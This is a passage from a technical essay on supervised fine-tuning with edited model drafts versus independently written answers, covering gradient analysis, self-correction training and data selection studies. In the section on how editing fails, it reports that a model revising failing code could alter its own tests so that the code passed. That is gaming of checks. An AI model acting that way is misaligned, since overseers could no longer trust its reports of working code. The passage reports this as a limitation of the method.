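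Meta steered answers this way in later rounds of training Llama 3, using system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. The prompts set the tone, style and formatting of the answers, and the reward model then chose among them. For code, the prompts led to more comments and clearer variable names, and in one example in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, to a program that needed less memory. If the training examples left out the system prompts, this is context distillation followed by filtering with a reward model. Bai and colleagues stopped using context distillation to prepare their models for RL because its benefit was small compared with the gain from RL itself.

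A more recent method gives the model an instruction that responds to a particular mistake. Lambert describes how the software company Cursor used it to train Composer 2.5, a coding model from 2026. A judge checks the model's attempts for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that follow, and the model is then trained towards those probabilities without the hint. This is closer to editing than ordinary context distillation is, because the hint responds to a fault found in one attempt and everything before it stays the same. However, the target model still produces the correction. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they sampled answers under an instruction and then had a model rewrite them.

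### Training a model to edit

SFT on an edited example doesn't use the draft. The loss is −log p(y₁|x), where x is the prompt and y₁ is the edited answer, so the model learns to give the edited answer directly. A developer can instead train a model to make the edit by adding the draft y₀ to the input, which changes the loss to −log p(y₁|x, y₀). The model can then lower its loss a lot by copying. If editors typically keep nine tokens in ten, it can predict most of the edited answer by repeating the draft.

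That probably explains why, after SFT, the editing model in *HelpSteer3* left about 30% of responses unchanged even when the comments pointed to clear improvements. The researchers fixed the problem with RL, using a reward model they had trained to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies.

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small model, also called Aligner, that takes a question and another model's draft and produces a corrected answer. They collected drafts from eight open models and had GPT-4, the largest Llama 2 chat model and human annotators revise them under principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Drafts that already met the principles were left unchanged. The researchers first trained Aligner to copy drafts exactly, then to make real corrections, and this warm-up improved the final results. The idea is that a model that can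 already reproduce an answer only has to learn what to change, so it can be much smaller than the model whose answers it corrects.

Across 11 models, adding the 7-billion-parameter Aligner raised harmlessness by 23.8% on average. Helpfulness rose by an average of 68.9% on tests of empathy and reasoning about dialogues, the figure in the paper's abstract, and by 21.9% on two sets of safety questions, the figure in its results section. On a test of truthfulness, the average gain was only 4%, and GPT-4's score fell slightly. A small reviser can soften a larger model's answer or make it more forthcoming, but it can probably add few facts.

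Aligner does not change the model that writes the drafts. That model keeps making the same mistakes, so Aligner has to run on every draft.

A single model can also learn both to answer and to correct its answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to do this on competition mathematics. The model gave an answer, received a message that there might be an error, and tried again, with no indication of whether the first answer was right.

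They first tried SFT on fixed correction traces, which are records of a first attempt followed by a better one. One dataset contained the model's own successful corrections. Another paired wrong answers with right ones to the same problem. They also extended each dataset with traces in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. The last row below is for SCoRe, the RL method they developed afterwards.

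| Training data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus traces right both times | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus traces right both times | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
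| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SFT mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. The best of the fixed datasets produced a net gain of 1.8 percentage points between attempts, or nine problems in a test of 500. After training on the last of the four datasets, the model stopped correcting its answers. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then make only superficial changes, if any.

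They found a second problem, which they call distribution shift. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the first attempts in the fixed dataset but worse at correcting its own, because its own mistakes no longer matched those in the data. The same happened with code. A model trained on paired answers repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs, up from 47.3% before training, but when it tried to correct its own programs, its accuracy dropped by 1.8 points.

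SCoRe addresses both problems by training the model on its own fresh attempts. In its first stage, RL rewards right second attempts while a KL penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's, so the model can't succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second, α(r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive constant and r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it spoils a right one, and zero otherwise. In mathematics, accuracy rose 4.4 points from the first attempt to the second, and removing either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved this gain.

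These results are about learning to correct, so they don't show that SFT on finished corrections fails. But distribution shift probably affects edited seed examples too. An edit fixes a fault the target model had when it generated the draft, and after some training the model may have different faults. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and collected new preference and SFT data in each.

An editing model can also produce seeds for other models. The Nvidia researchers ran their system on about 22,600 prompts and trained models on the edited answers alone. The model that had written the drafts improved from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The system edited several drafts per prompt and a reward model chose among the results, so the training data was filtered as well as edited. A comparison of the answers before any training suggests that the editing helped. Choosing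 the best of 16 unedited samples scored 88.5, while editing 8 drafts and choosing the best result scored 91.0, for roughly the same amount of generated text. The margins of error meet at 90.0 but do not overlap.

### How editing fails

The evidence on editing comes largely from drafts that were already fairly good, or from repairs of one fault at a time, so it may not carry over to a model that does a task badly. *HelpSteer3* excluded any response that most readers had rated unhelpful, on the grounds that it would need rewriting entirely. Llama 3's annotators started from the better of two responses, and Scheurer and colleagues asked for only the most important shortcoming.

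Revisers can also stop as soon as an answer is acceptable. When Llama 3 wrote a program that failed its tests, Meta had the model revise it, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. The model had also written the tests and could change them instead of the program, so a pass meant that the program and tests agreed, not necessarily that the program was correct.

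Editing an answer only until it is acceptable can still be better than discarding the example. Meta at first kept only coding answers that got full marks from a model acting as judge, but benchmark performance fell because the filter had removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised the answers to those prompts until they passed, which restored the balance between quality and difficulty.

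Omissions are harder to catch than errors because there is no text to correct. The revised wifi answer advises against hacking the neighbour's network, but it doesn't suggest asking the neighbour for the password or finding a public connection. The model was instructed to remove harmful content, and a missing suggestion isn't harmful content. Such omissions may be one reason helpfulness scores fell as Bai and colleagues added rounds of revision, although scores would also fall when answers stopped assisting with crimes.

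A reviser may also anchor on the draft, keeping its plan when a fresh start would be better. One of the successes that Kumar and colleagues present is an example. The problem asks how many different values a function can take after rounding down to a whole number. The draft lists the values as all the whole numbers up to 1 and concludes that there are infinitely many. The correction repeats that false statement almost word for word, then contradicts it in the next sentence by listing only three values: 1, 0 and −1. Three is right, so the corrected answer passes a check of the final result even though it still contains the draft's false statement.

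The evidence of anchoring is much weaker for human revisers. In the closest comparison, from Scheurer and colleagues, ideal summaries written by annotators avoided the draft's main shortcoming 74.0% of the time, against 57.4% for the best model revisions. This gap may not come from starting afresh, because the comparison is also between people and a model. The person who wrote each summary had also named the shortcoming, and had probably already read three model summaries of the same post. A proper test would give equally skilled people the same prompts and show the draft to only half of them.

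## Which parts of an answer training corrects

If one pharmacist corrects the model's draft answer about painkillers and another writes an answer without seeing the draft, their advice can be equally sound. But SFT on the two answers changes different parts of what the model writes, because training has the most effect where an answer departs from what the model would have predicted.

### The push on one token

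To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the score of token i. If the next token in the training answer is y, the loss is

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A small increase in any score zᵢ raises the second term by pᵢ times that increase. For the observed token y, the first term also falls by the full increase. The gradient is therefore p_y − 1 for the observed token and pᵢ for every other token. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the observed token's score in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers each other token's score in proportion to its own probability.

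Suppose the target model opens its answer to the dose question with "Yes" 70% of the time, "Please" 20% and "No" 10%. Training on an answer that opens with "No" raises the score of "No" by 0.9 and lowers the scores of "Yes" by 0.7 and "Please" by 0.2, each multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training on an answer that opens with "Yes" raises the score of "Yes" by only 0.3 times the learning rate.

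The rule also holds when the target is a distribution Q instead of one observed token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient is then p − Q, so a target equal to the model's own prediction does not change the model.

The push on a token never exceeds 1, however improbable the token is. Raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 takes an increase of about 4.4 in its score relative to the others, and the first push is 0.9. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.9 takes an increase of about 9.1, but the first push is only 0.999. This may partly explain why Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly.

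### The source minus the model

If the model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the pushes cancel on average. In the example, the model samples "Yes" 70% of the time, which pushes "Yes" up by 0.3, and something else 30% of the time, which pushes it down by 0.7. Weighted by frequency, these pushes are 0.21 and −0.21.

The same is true of whole answers. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), the expected gradient over the model's own samples is

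Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1. The result holds only on average. Training on any single sample still raises that sample's probability, and training many times on a small fixed set of samples will make the model repeat them.

Now let the answers come from some other source, which produces y with probability q(y). The expected first update is Σ q(y) ∇log π(y). Subtracting the zero above leaves its value unchanged and gives

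Σ (q(y) − π(y)) ∇log π(y).

Training corrects the difference between the model and the source. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, showing that SFT minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the model's. KL divergence in this direction heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to anything the demonstrator writes, so the model learns to cover the demonstrator's whole range.

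When someone writes the answers from scratch, SFT corrects every difference between those answers and the model's own, because the formula has no term for which differences the developer cared about. As one would expect, the PALMS model picked up the phrase "still others" along with the intended view of beauty.

For edited examples, suppose that a reviser turns each draft d into an answer e(d) and leaves good drafts as they are. The expected update is the average of ∇log π(e(d)) over drafts. Because the average of ∇log π(d) is zero, it is also the average of

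∇log π(e(d)) − ∇log π(d).

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and each token's term depends only on that token and the text before it. The terms before the first change are therefore the same for the draft and the edit, and they cancel when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. If the draft was left unchanged, all the terms cancel. A contrastive objective, a loss computed from the difference between two answers, can get this cancellation within each pair, while SFT gets it only on average over many drafts.

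The cancellation also depends on keeping the good drafts. Chen and colleagues describe sampling their repaired programs by drawing a program that fails its tests, obtaining a comment on it, revising it, and keeping the revision if it passes. Every draft has therefore failed, so any opening that survives revision comes from a failed program, and SFT makes that opening somewhat more likely. This does no harm if the fault came later by chance, but if the opening led to the fault, SFT teaches the model to start badly and then recover.

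### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Let r(y) be 1 if an answer passes a filter and 0 if it fails, and let Z be the model's pass rate, Σ π(y) r(y). The filtered samples have the distribution q(y) = π(y) r(y) / Z. Putting this into the expected update gives

(1/Z) Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇Z / Z.

∇Z is the policy gradient of reinforcement learning, the direction that most quickly raises the expected reward when a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the factor 1/Z to normalisation, since REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, averages over all the samples, while SFT averages over only the successes. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simplifies GRPO, an algorithm common in training reasoning models, and obtains a gradient of the same form as SFT on the model's own successful answers.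 *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM among the methods that follow this pattern.

The factor matters when a developer combines prompts. Suppose a model passes half its attempts at one prompt and one in twenty at another. If the developer samples each prompt twenty times and keeps every pass, the easy prompt supplies about ten examples and the hard one about one. These counts cancel the division by Z, so the total follows the ordinary policy gradient. If the developer keeps one pass per prompt, the hard prompt has ten times as much influence, relative to the easy one, as it would under that gradient.

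A filter treats all passing answers the same. If nine in ten of the model's safe answers say "no" without referring the user to a pharmacist, nine in ten of the filtered samples will too. Referrals become more common only if the test requires one and the model sometimes gives one unprompted. If every answer passes, the filter removes nothing and the expected update is zero.

### The painkiller answers in numbers

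This example uses slightly shorter versions of the two answers and counts each word as one token. The edited answer is "No, a double dose is not safe if the pain is bad," and the from-scratch answer is "Please keep to the labelled dose; a pharmacist can suggest something stronger." Both have twelve words. In this example, the model gives invented probabilities of 0.9 to each of the nine words the reviser kept, 0.1 to each of the three changed words ("No", "not" and "safe"), and 0.2 to each word of the from-scratch answer. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

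| Words | Number | Probability of each | Total loss | Total push on the observed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the edit | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Changed in the edit | 3 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| From scratch | 12 | 0.2 | 19.3 | 9.6 |

The edited answer has a loss of about 7.9 nats, and the three changed words account for 88% of it. Their share of the push is smaller, at 75%, because a word's loss grows without limit as its probability falls, while the push on it cannot exceed 1. By both measures, most of the correction falls on the verdict about doubling.

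The from-scratch answer has a total loss of about 19.3 nats, spread evenly across its words. Training therefore pushes "Please" as hard as "pharmacist", although "pharmacist" is the most useful word in the answer and "Please" only makes it more polite. A developer who uses this answer to teach the referral also changes the model's tone. At the first word, however, both answers push the dangerous "Yes" down by 0.7, the probability the model gave it, regardless of which word replaces it.

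With these numbers, the model would produce the exact edit about once in 2,600 samples and the exact from-scratch answer about once in 244 million. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, treat SFT on a written answer as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for that exact answer and 0 for everything else. Their formula weights the answer by 1/π, where π is the model's probability of producing it. The weight would be 244 million for the from-scratch answer, and they argue that such weights make training unstable. This seems overstated, because the weight applies in a hypothetical process that samples from the model. The answer would turn up there only once in 244 million tries, so the two factors multiply to 1. SFT takes the answer from the dataset, and the gradient on each token's score stays below 1. The formula does show how much more weight SFT gives an improbable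 answer than reinforcement learning with the same reward would.

Real token probabilities are much less even. Wu and colleagues found that the least probable tokens in mathematics solutions were generally connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. If that holds for other kinds of text, much of the effect of training on another author's answer is to change the model's habits of phrasing.

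### Changing the weight on surprising tokens

Researchers can test this account by changing how much each token counts in training while keeping the model and the answers the same. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already strong in mathematics, on written solutions. Ordinary SFT raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.0 to 17.0. When they gave no weight to tokens the model had assigned a probability below 0.2, the score reached 32.0 instead. Training on only the most probable tenth of the tokens also beat ordinary SFT.

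Wu and colleagues' Dynamic Fine-Tuning is a gentler method that multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which changes the push from 1 − p to p(1 − p). In their tests, the same small model scored 31.6 with this method and 18.0 with ordinary SFT. On the olympiad problems in those tests, ordinary SFT lowered the model's score from 15.9 to 12.6, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.1.

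The advantage disappears when the model lacks the knowledge. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained models on puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The average probability of a training token was about 0.01, compared with about 0.8 for mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after ordinary SFT and none after training with the p(1 − p) push. The three smaller or older models they tried solved under 2% with either loss, so the evidence for this contrast comes mainly from one model. In medicine, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed roughly equally. Wu and colleagues found a similar reversal on factual questions from web users. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while their own method lowered it to 30.1%.

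*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why no fixed weighting of tokens can be right. A token may be improbable because it carries something the model needs to learn, or because the model has a good alternative and the writer phrased things differently or made a mistake. SFT gives both kinds of token the same weight, and a loss that reduces the weight of improbable tokens reduces it for both.

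I'm not sure how much of the gain in mathematics comes from avoiding bad corrections. These scores average 16 answers per problem, and Wu and colleagues sampled theirs from the model's full distribution. If a model's most likely answer was already right before training, becoming more certain of it raises the score on such a test. A method from Li, He and colleagues makes it more plausible that certainty explains some of the gain. After ordinary SFT, it adjusts how strongly the learned changes apply to each token, solely to make predictions more certain. The model still reads the written solutions as context in this stage, but the loss doesn't reward predicting them. The method beat Dynamic Fine-Tuning by five points on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reversal on puzzles and facts is better evidence for the correction account, since greater certainty cannot supply knowledge a model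 doesn't have.

None of these experiments used edited answers, but a developer who adopts one of these losses to protect a model from another author's style could also keep it from learning the corrections in edited data. A cutoff at 0.2 would drop "No", "not" and "safe" from the painkiller edit and train only on the nine words the model had already written. Under p(1 − p), a changed word at 0.1 and a kept word at 0.9 both get a push of 0.09, so the three changed words get only a quarter of the total.

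### Corrections that spread

An edit can make the kept words harder to predict by changing the text before them, which the division into kept and changed words ignores. "Not safe if the pain is bad" sounds as though a double dose might be safe for milder pain, which is why the full version of the edit has "even" before "if". Without "even", a competent model might give "if" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.9. That would add 1.1 nats to the loss and lower the changed words' share of it from 88% to 77%. Conversely, later words in an edit can be easy to predict, as "safe" may be after "not".

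The push on a score isn't the whole effect either, because every prediction uses the same parameters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which concerns models that refuse harmless requests, sets out an equation from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland for the effect of one training step on a different prompt. In simplified notation,

Δlog π(y|x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

G is the gradient at the trained prompt x, which is the predictions minus the observed token. K measures how much a parameter change that moves the scores for x also moves the scores for another prompt x′. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, and η is the learning rate. If K is close to zero, the correction has little effect on x′. If K is large, a "No" learned from the painkiller question can spread to a question about taking vitamin C twice a day, where "Yes" may be the better answer.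 A minimal edit makes G small for most of the answer but does not directly control K.

Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* hypothesizes that this spread could strengthen certain hallucinations, in which a model uses phrases or facts from the answer to one question when answering another. This would apply to both edited and from-scratch answers, though a model could borrow more from an answer with more new content. How much this spread can harm a model's other abilities depends on many other conditions, including the mix of training data.

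The formula with q − π describes only the first update, and the balance shifts as training continues. Suppose repeated training has raised "No", "not" and "safe" to 0.9, while the kept words are still at 0.9. Each word now gets a push of 0.1, and three quarters of the total falls on the nine words from the draft. From then on, training mainly makes the model more certain of its old phrasing and plan. The first-update result would still roughly hold over the two passes in PALMS, but I would not rely on it for the 16 in InstructGPT.

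### Errors that compound

During SFT, the model predicts each token of an answer from the earlier tokens in the training example, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. Sun treats SFT as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. SFT teaches the model what to do in the expert's states, which may differ from the states the model reaches itself.

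Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Let ε be the probability that the learner makes a mistake in a state the expert would visit, T the number of steps, and J the expected total cost, with each step costing at most 1. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T appears because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can take it into unfamiliar states, where every remaining step may go wrong. Some tasks do behave this badly. The paper gives a formula for one sequence task. Under this formula, a learner that errs 1% of the time after correct text makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it continues from its own output, instead of the one its error rate suggests. The formula fits, for example, a sequence of identical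 yes-or-no outputs in which the learner copies the last one, so an error persists until another error undoes it.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add these decisions to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat.

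With enough rounds and data, at least one of the resulting learners satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1).

Here ε_N is the error of the best single learner on the states visited over N rounds, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Mistakes in written answers probably vary in how easily they can be corrected. A writer can retract a wrong sentence in the next one, but a program with the wrong structure may have to be rewritten from the start.

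An edited example contains one decision of the kind DAgger collects. The model wrote the text before the first change, so the reviser's first new token shows what to do in a state the model reached. After that token, the text follows a path the model didn't take. DAgger would also collect the expert's action after the mistake, but a reviser removes the mistake, so the example can't show how to recover from it. The closest equivalent in text is to keep "Yes, a double dose is fine" in the context and train only on the expert's next words, perhaps "No, that was wrong." Kumar and colleagues' correction traces resemble this, but their model failed to fix the new mistakes it made, which shows why DAgger repeats its second step after each round of training.

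An edit's advantage over an answer written from scratch depends on where it first changes the model's draft. The painkiller edit changes the first word, so it shares only the question with the draft, just as the from-scratch answer does. If a model writes forty correct lines of a program and makes an error in the forty-first, the edit trains it at the point where it went wrong. A programmer working from scratch would probably have chosen a different structure by the third line, so their forty-first line might handle a situation the model would never reach.

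## Gains on the target task from edited and independent answers

A model should learn more from a correction at the point where it goes wrong than from a different answer, but few experiments have compared the two on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues did so with their repaired Python programs, and the human repairs produced much larger gains than independent programs. It is less clear that the repairs did better because they began as the model's own drafts.

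### Repaired and reference programs

The target model was CodeGen-Mono, a code model with 6.1 billion parameters. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 exercises for beginners. Each exercise has three tests and a reference program written independently of CodeGen-Mono. The annotators worked on the 321 exercises that CodeGen-Mono had failed in all 30 attempts, and for each they chose a failed attempt that seemed easy to fix.

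The researchers trained a second copy of CodeGen-Mono to revise failed programs using people's comments, with 44 of the repairs as training data. It produced at least one passing program for 78 of 128 further exercises. Each condition in the comparison trained on these 78 exercises, with programs from a different source.

The test used 100 other exercises, including some that the untrained model could already solve. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

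| Training programs | Starting text | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP reference programs | The exercise | 22% | 63% |
| Human minimal edits | A failed draft | 33% | 68% |
| Edits by the trained reviser | A failed draft and a human comment | 36% | 68% |
| Edits by InstructGPT, shown one example | A failed draft and its own comment | 19% | 55% |
| Edits by InstructGPT, shown two examples | A failed draft and its own comment | 25% | 59% |

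The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. With 100 test exercises, the standard error of a single pass@1 rate could be almost five points, though comparing models on the same exercises probably reduces the error. The 11-point gap between the human edits and the reference programs is therefore probably real, but the 3-point gap between the human edits and the reviser's could easily be chance. Tuning doesn't explain the reviser's lead, because the researchers searched for the best training settings for every other condition but gave the reviser's edits the settings that had worked best for the reference programs.

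Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference programs were harder to learn from because they were less familiar to CodeGen-Mono. They found more programs with a perplexity of 100 or above among the reference programs than among the human edits or the reviser's edits. This fits the gradient account, in which improbable tokens produce large gradients whether or not they matter to the task. But they describe the three distributions as similar, and the sets are so small that the difference may be only a handful of programs. The paper doesn't report retraining without those high-perplexity programs, which would have tested the explanation.

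InstructGPT also edited CodeGen-Mono's drafts, but training on those edits did not improve the model, so starting from a draft is not enough. In a sample of 50 of InstructGPT's comments, 14% identified nothing to fix and 8% were irrelevant, though its programs were often still correct. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on only InstructGPT's passing edits, from up to 200 exercises, and it still performed worse than it had after training on 78 of the reviser's edits. They don't report how much of each draft InstructGPT kept or how familiar its programs were to CodeGen-Mono, so heavy rewriting or something else about its code could explain the result.

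The choice of exercises also favoured editing. Annotators could skip an exercise if every draft needed extensive correction, the researchers discarded repairs that changed too much, and the reviser then had to succeed as well. Only 195 human repairs remained after the first two steps, whereas the reference programs cover all 321 exercises. Matching the prompts was the right way to isolate the effect of origin, but a developer who already had the reference programs could have trained on many more of them at no extra cost, and nobody tested whether 78 edits would work better than that larger set.

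### Summaries of Reddit posts

In a larger comparison, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned separate GPT-3 models on 5,000 revised summaries, the annotators' own 5,000 ideal summaries, and the 5,000 unedited drafts. Evaluators then ranked the models' summaries of 698 new posts against summaries that people had written.

The model trained on revisions beat the human summary 31.3% of the time, against 28.9% for the model trained on human summaries and 27.3% for the one trained on drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 2.4-point lead of revisions over human summaries is about one standard error of the difference. In a second evaluation, which compared the same summaries with a different set of alternatives, the lead shrank to 0.6 points (36.0% against 35.4%).

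The tie occurred even though the human summaries were much better examples. Evaluators preferred them to the original drafts 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the revisions. GPT-3 apparently learned less from each human summary than its quality would suggest. Unfamiliar wording may be part of the reason, since GPT-3's average loss per token before training was 1.61 on the human summaries and 1.37 on the revisions.

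Length is another possible reason. The human summaries averaged 41 tokens, while the drafts averaged 29. When the researchers tested the trained models, they stopped every summary at 48 tokens and deleted any unfinished last sentence. If a model had learned to write longer summaries, more of them would have lost their last sentence. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

The researchers expected that training on revisions would also change GPT-3 less than training on human summaries, but it changed the model more, so familiar training text doesn't guarantee a small change. The KL divergence from the original model was 1.10 nats after training on revisions and 0.55 after training on human summaries. They measured this on text that the models produced without a post to summarise, so it reflects general drift more than changes in summarising.

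Choosing among the trained model's samples mattered more than training on either kind of answer. When the researchers sampled 64 summaries per post from the model trained on revisions and had a reward model pick one, the win rate rose from 36.0% to 50.8%. The team's earlier study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, reports a 51% win rate after training on just 100 revisions, but the two rates are not comparable. The earlier study compared its model's summaries with ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts, and evaluators preferred the later study's human summaries to summaries of that kind 72% of the time.

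### The same writer with different starting texts

Both experiments change the author as well as the starting text. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* comes closer to separating the two, because GPT-4 both wrote answers from scratch and edited drafts for the same prompts. The table averages the paper's accuracy figures over its five datasets, which cover mathematics, common sense and code. The perplexity averages come from the paper itself and were measured with the target model before training.

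| Training answers | Mistral accuracy | Mistral perplexity | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from scratch | 46.8% | 3.81 | 31.8% | 3.58 |
| GPT-4's edits of the target model's drafts | 46.8% | 2.47 | 33.2% | 2.75 |
| GPT-4's edits of the other model's drafts | 46.9% | 3.51 | 32.2% | 3.32 |
| Human-written | 38.4% | | 29.3% | |

For Mistral, the starting text made no difference on average, even though having GPT-4 edit Mistral's own drafts cut perplexity by a third. Llama 2 gained 1.4 points from edits of its own drafts, but most of that gain comes from HumanEval, a code benchmark with only 164 problems. The researchers take the near tie as support for familiarity, since the edited answers were shorter and less detailed than GPT-4's own. GPT-4 also often failed to correct a draft completely, so some edited answers were still wrong. Familiarity may have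 made up for those errors, or neither may have mattered much. Removing the wrong answers from every set would help show which explanation is right.

Mistral improved much more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when trained on GPT-4's solutions than on human ones. It scored 41.3% before training, 43.4% after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. Greater detail does not seem to explain the difference. When Mistral was trained on human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded into detailed steps, it scored only 50.6%, although these were the longest answers of all.

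The researchers also tried to vary familiarity alone by having GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorting the versions by perplexity. The less familiar set gave lower accuracy in all twelve comparisons. On algebra problems, for example, Mistral scored 30.3% with GPT-4's familiar versions and 23.1% with its unfamiliar ones. But the scores for Claude's familiar versions are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for its original answers, which suggests that the unfamiliar versions were the paraphrases. If so, paraphrasing may have introduced mistakes or awkward phrasing that could account for some of the loss.

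In a simpler test without a stronger model, Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style, and the researchers kept only the rewrites with correct final answers. Training on these raised Mistral's GSM8K score to 51.0%, with only 737 examples instead of 1,000. Few of the algebra rewrites passed, but training on them gave 19.6% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for the original human solutions to the same 240 problems. Mistral may have spelled out steps that the human writers skipped, but its only source of new knowledge was the solutions themselves. This result is therefore better evidence for the familiarity explanation than any result involving GPT-4.

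### Choosing the most familiar answer

A developer can also select familiar answers from independent ones, without editing any. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) proposes a selection method called GRAPE, which collects several answers to each prompt x, computes the probability π(y|x) that the target model gives to each answer y, and trains the model on the most probable one.

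The researchers' first experiment used about 80,800 prompts in coding, mathematics and logic. Six models supplied candidate answers, and the researchers kept only the valid ones. The figures are average scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Target model | Original dataset | Answers from Llama 3.1 405B | Three times as many answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
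| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE beat answers from the strongest model in the pool for every target. But the reported gain for Qwen is probably too large. After training on the original dataset, Qwen's two scores on the TheoremQA benchmark are identical to those of Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error. Without that benchmark, GRAPE's lead over the original dataset for Qwen falls from 11.6 points to 7.4.

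A second experiment compared the most probable answer with a random one and with the least probable, using 350,400 prompts from the public training data of two open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 with the most probable answers, 32.8 with random ones and 30.8 with the least probable, and the other two targets showed the same order. (The paper's table labels the lowest row "Highest", apparently by mistake.) This steady decline would be expected if fit predicts the gain. But muddled answers are also improbable, and the researchers did not filter for quality here, so some of the decline may come from worse answers.

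They reduced this problem by drawing ten answers per prompt from a single model, Qwen2.5 72B, and training Mistral on the most familiar ones. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Mistral's win rate was 33.1%, compared with 24.3% when it was trained on an existing dataset of Qwen2.5 72B's answers. After the benchmark's correction for length, these rates were 28.1% and 25.8%, so much of the improvement seems to come from the length of the answers Mistral learned to write.

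An answer's familiarity to the model seems useful for choosing among good answers, but it is a poor reason to prefer an answer from which the model can learn nothing new. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, sampled answers from it, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those samples. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 this way, compared with 36.8 when it trained on the original dataset, and the two other models they tried also did worse. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety. The samples also came from a weaker source than the original answers did, and they would have passed on its mistakes.

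### Stronger and more distant teachers

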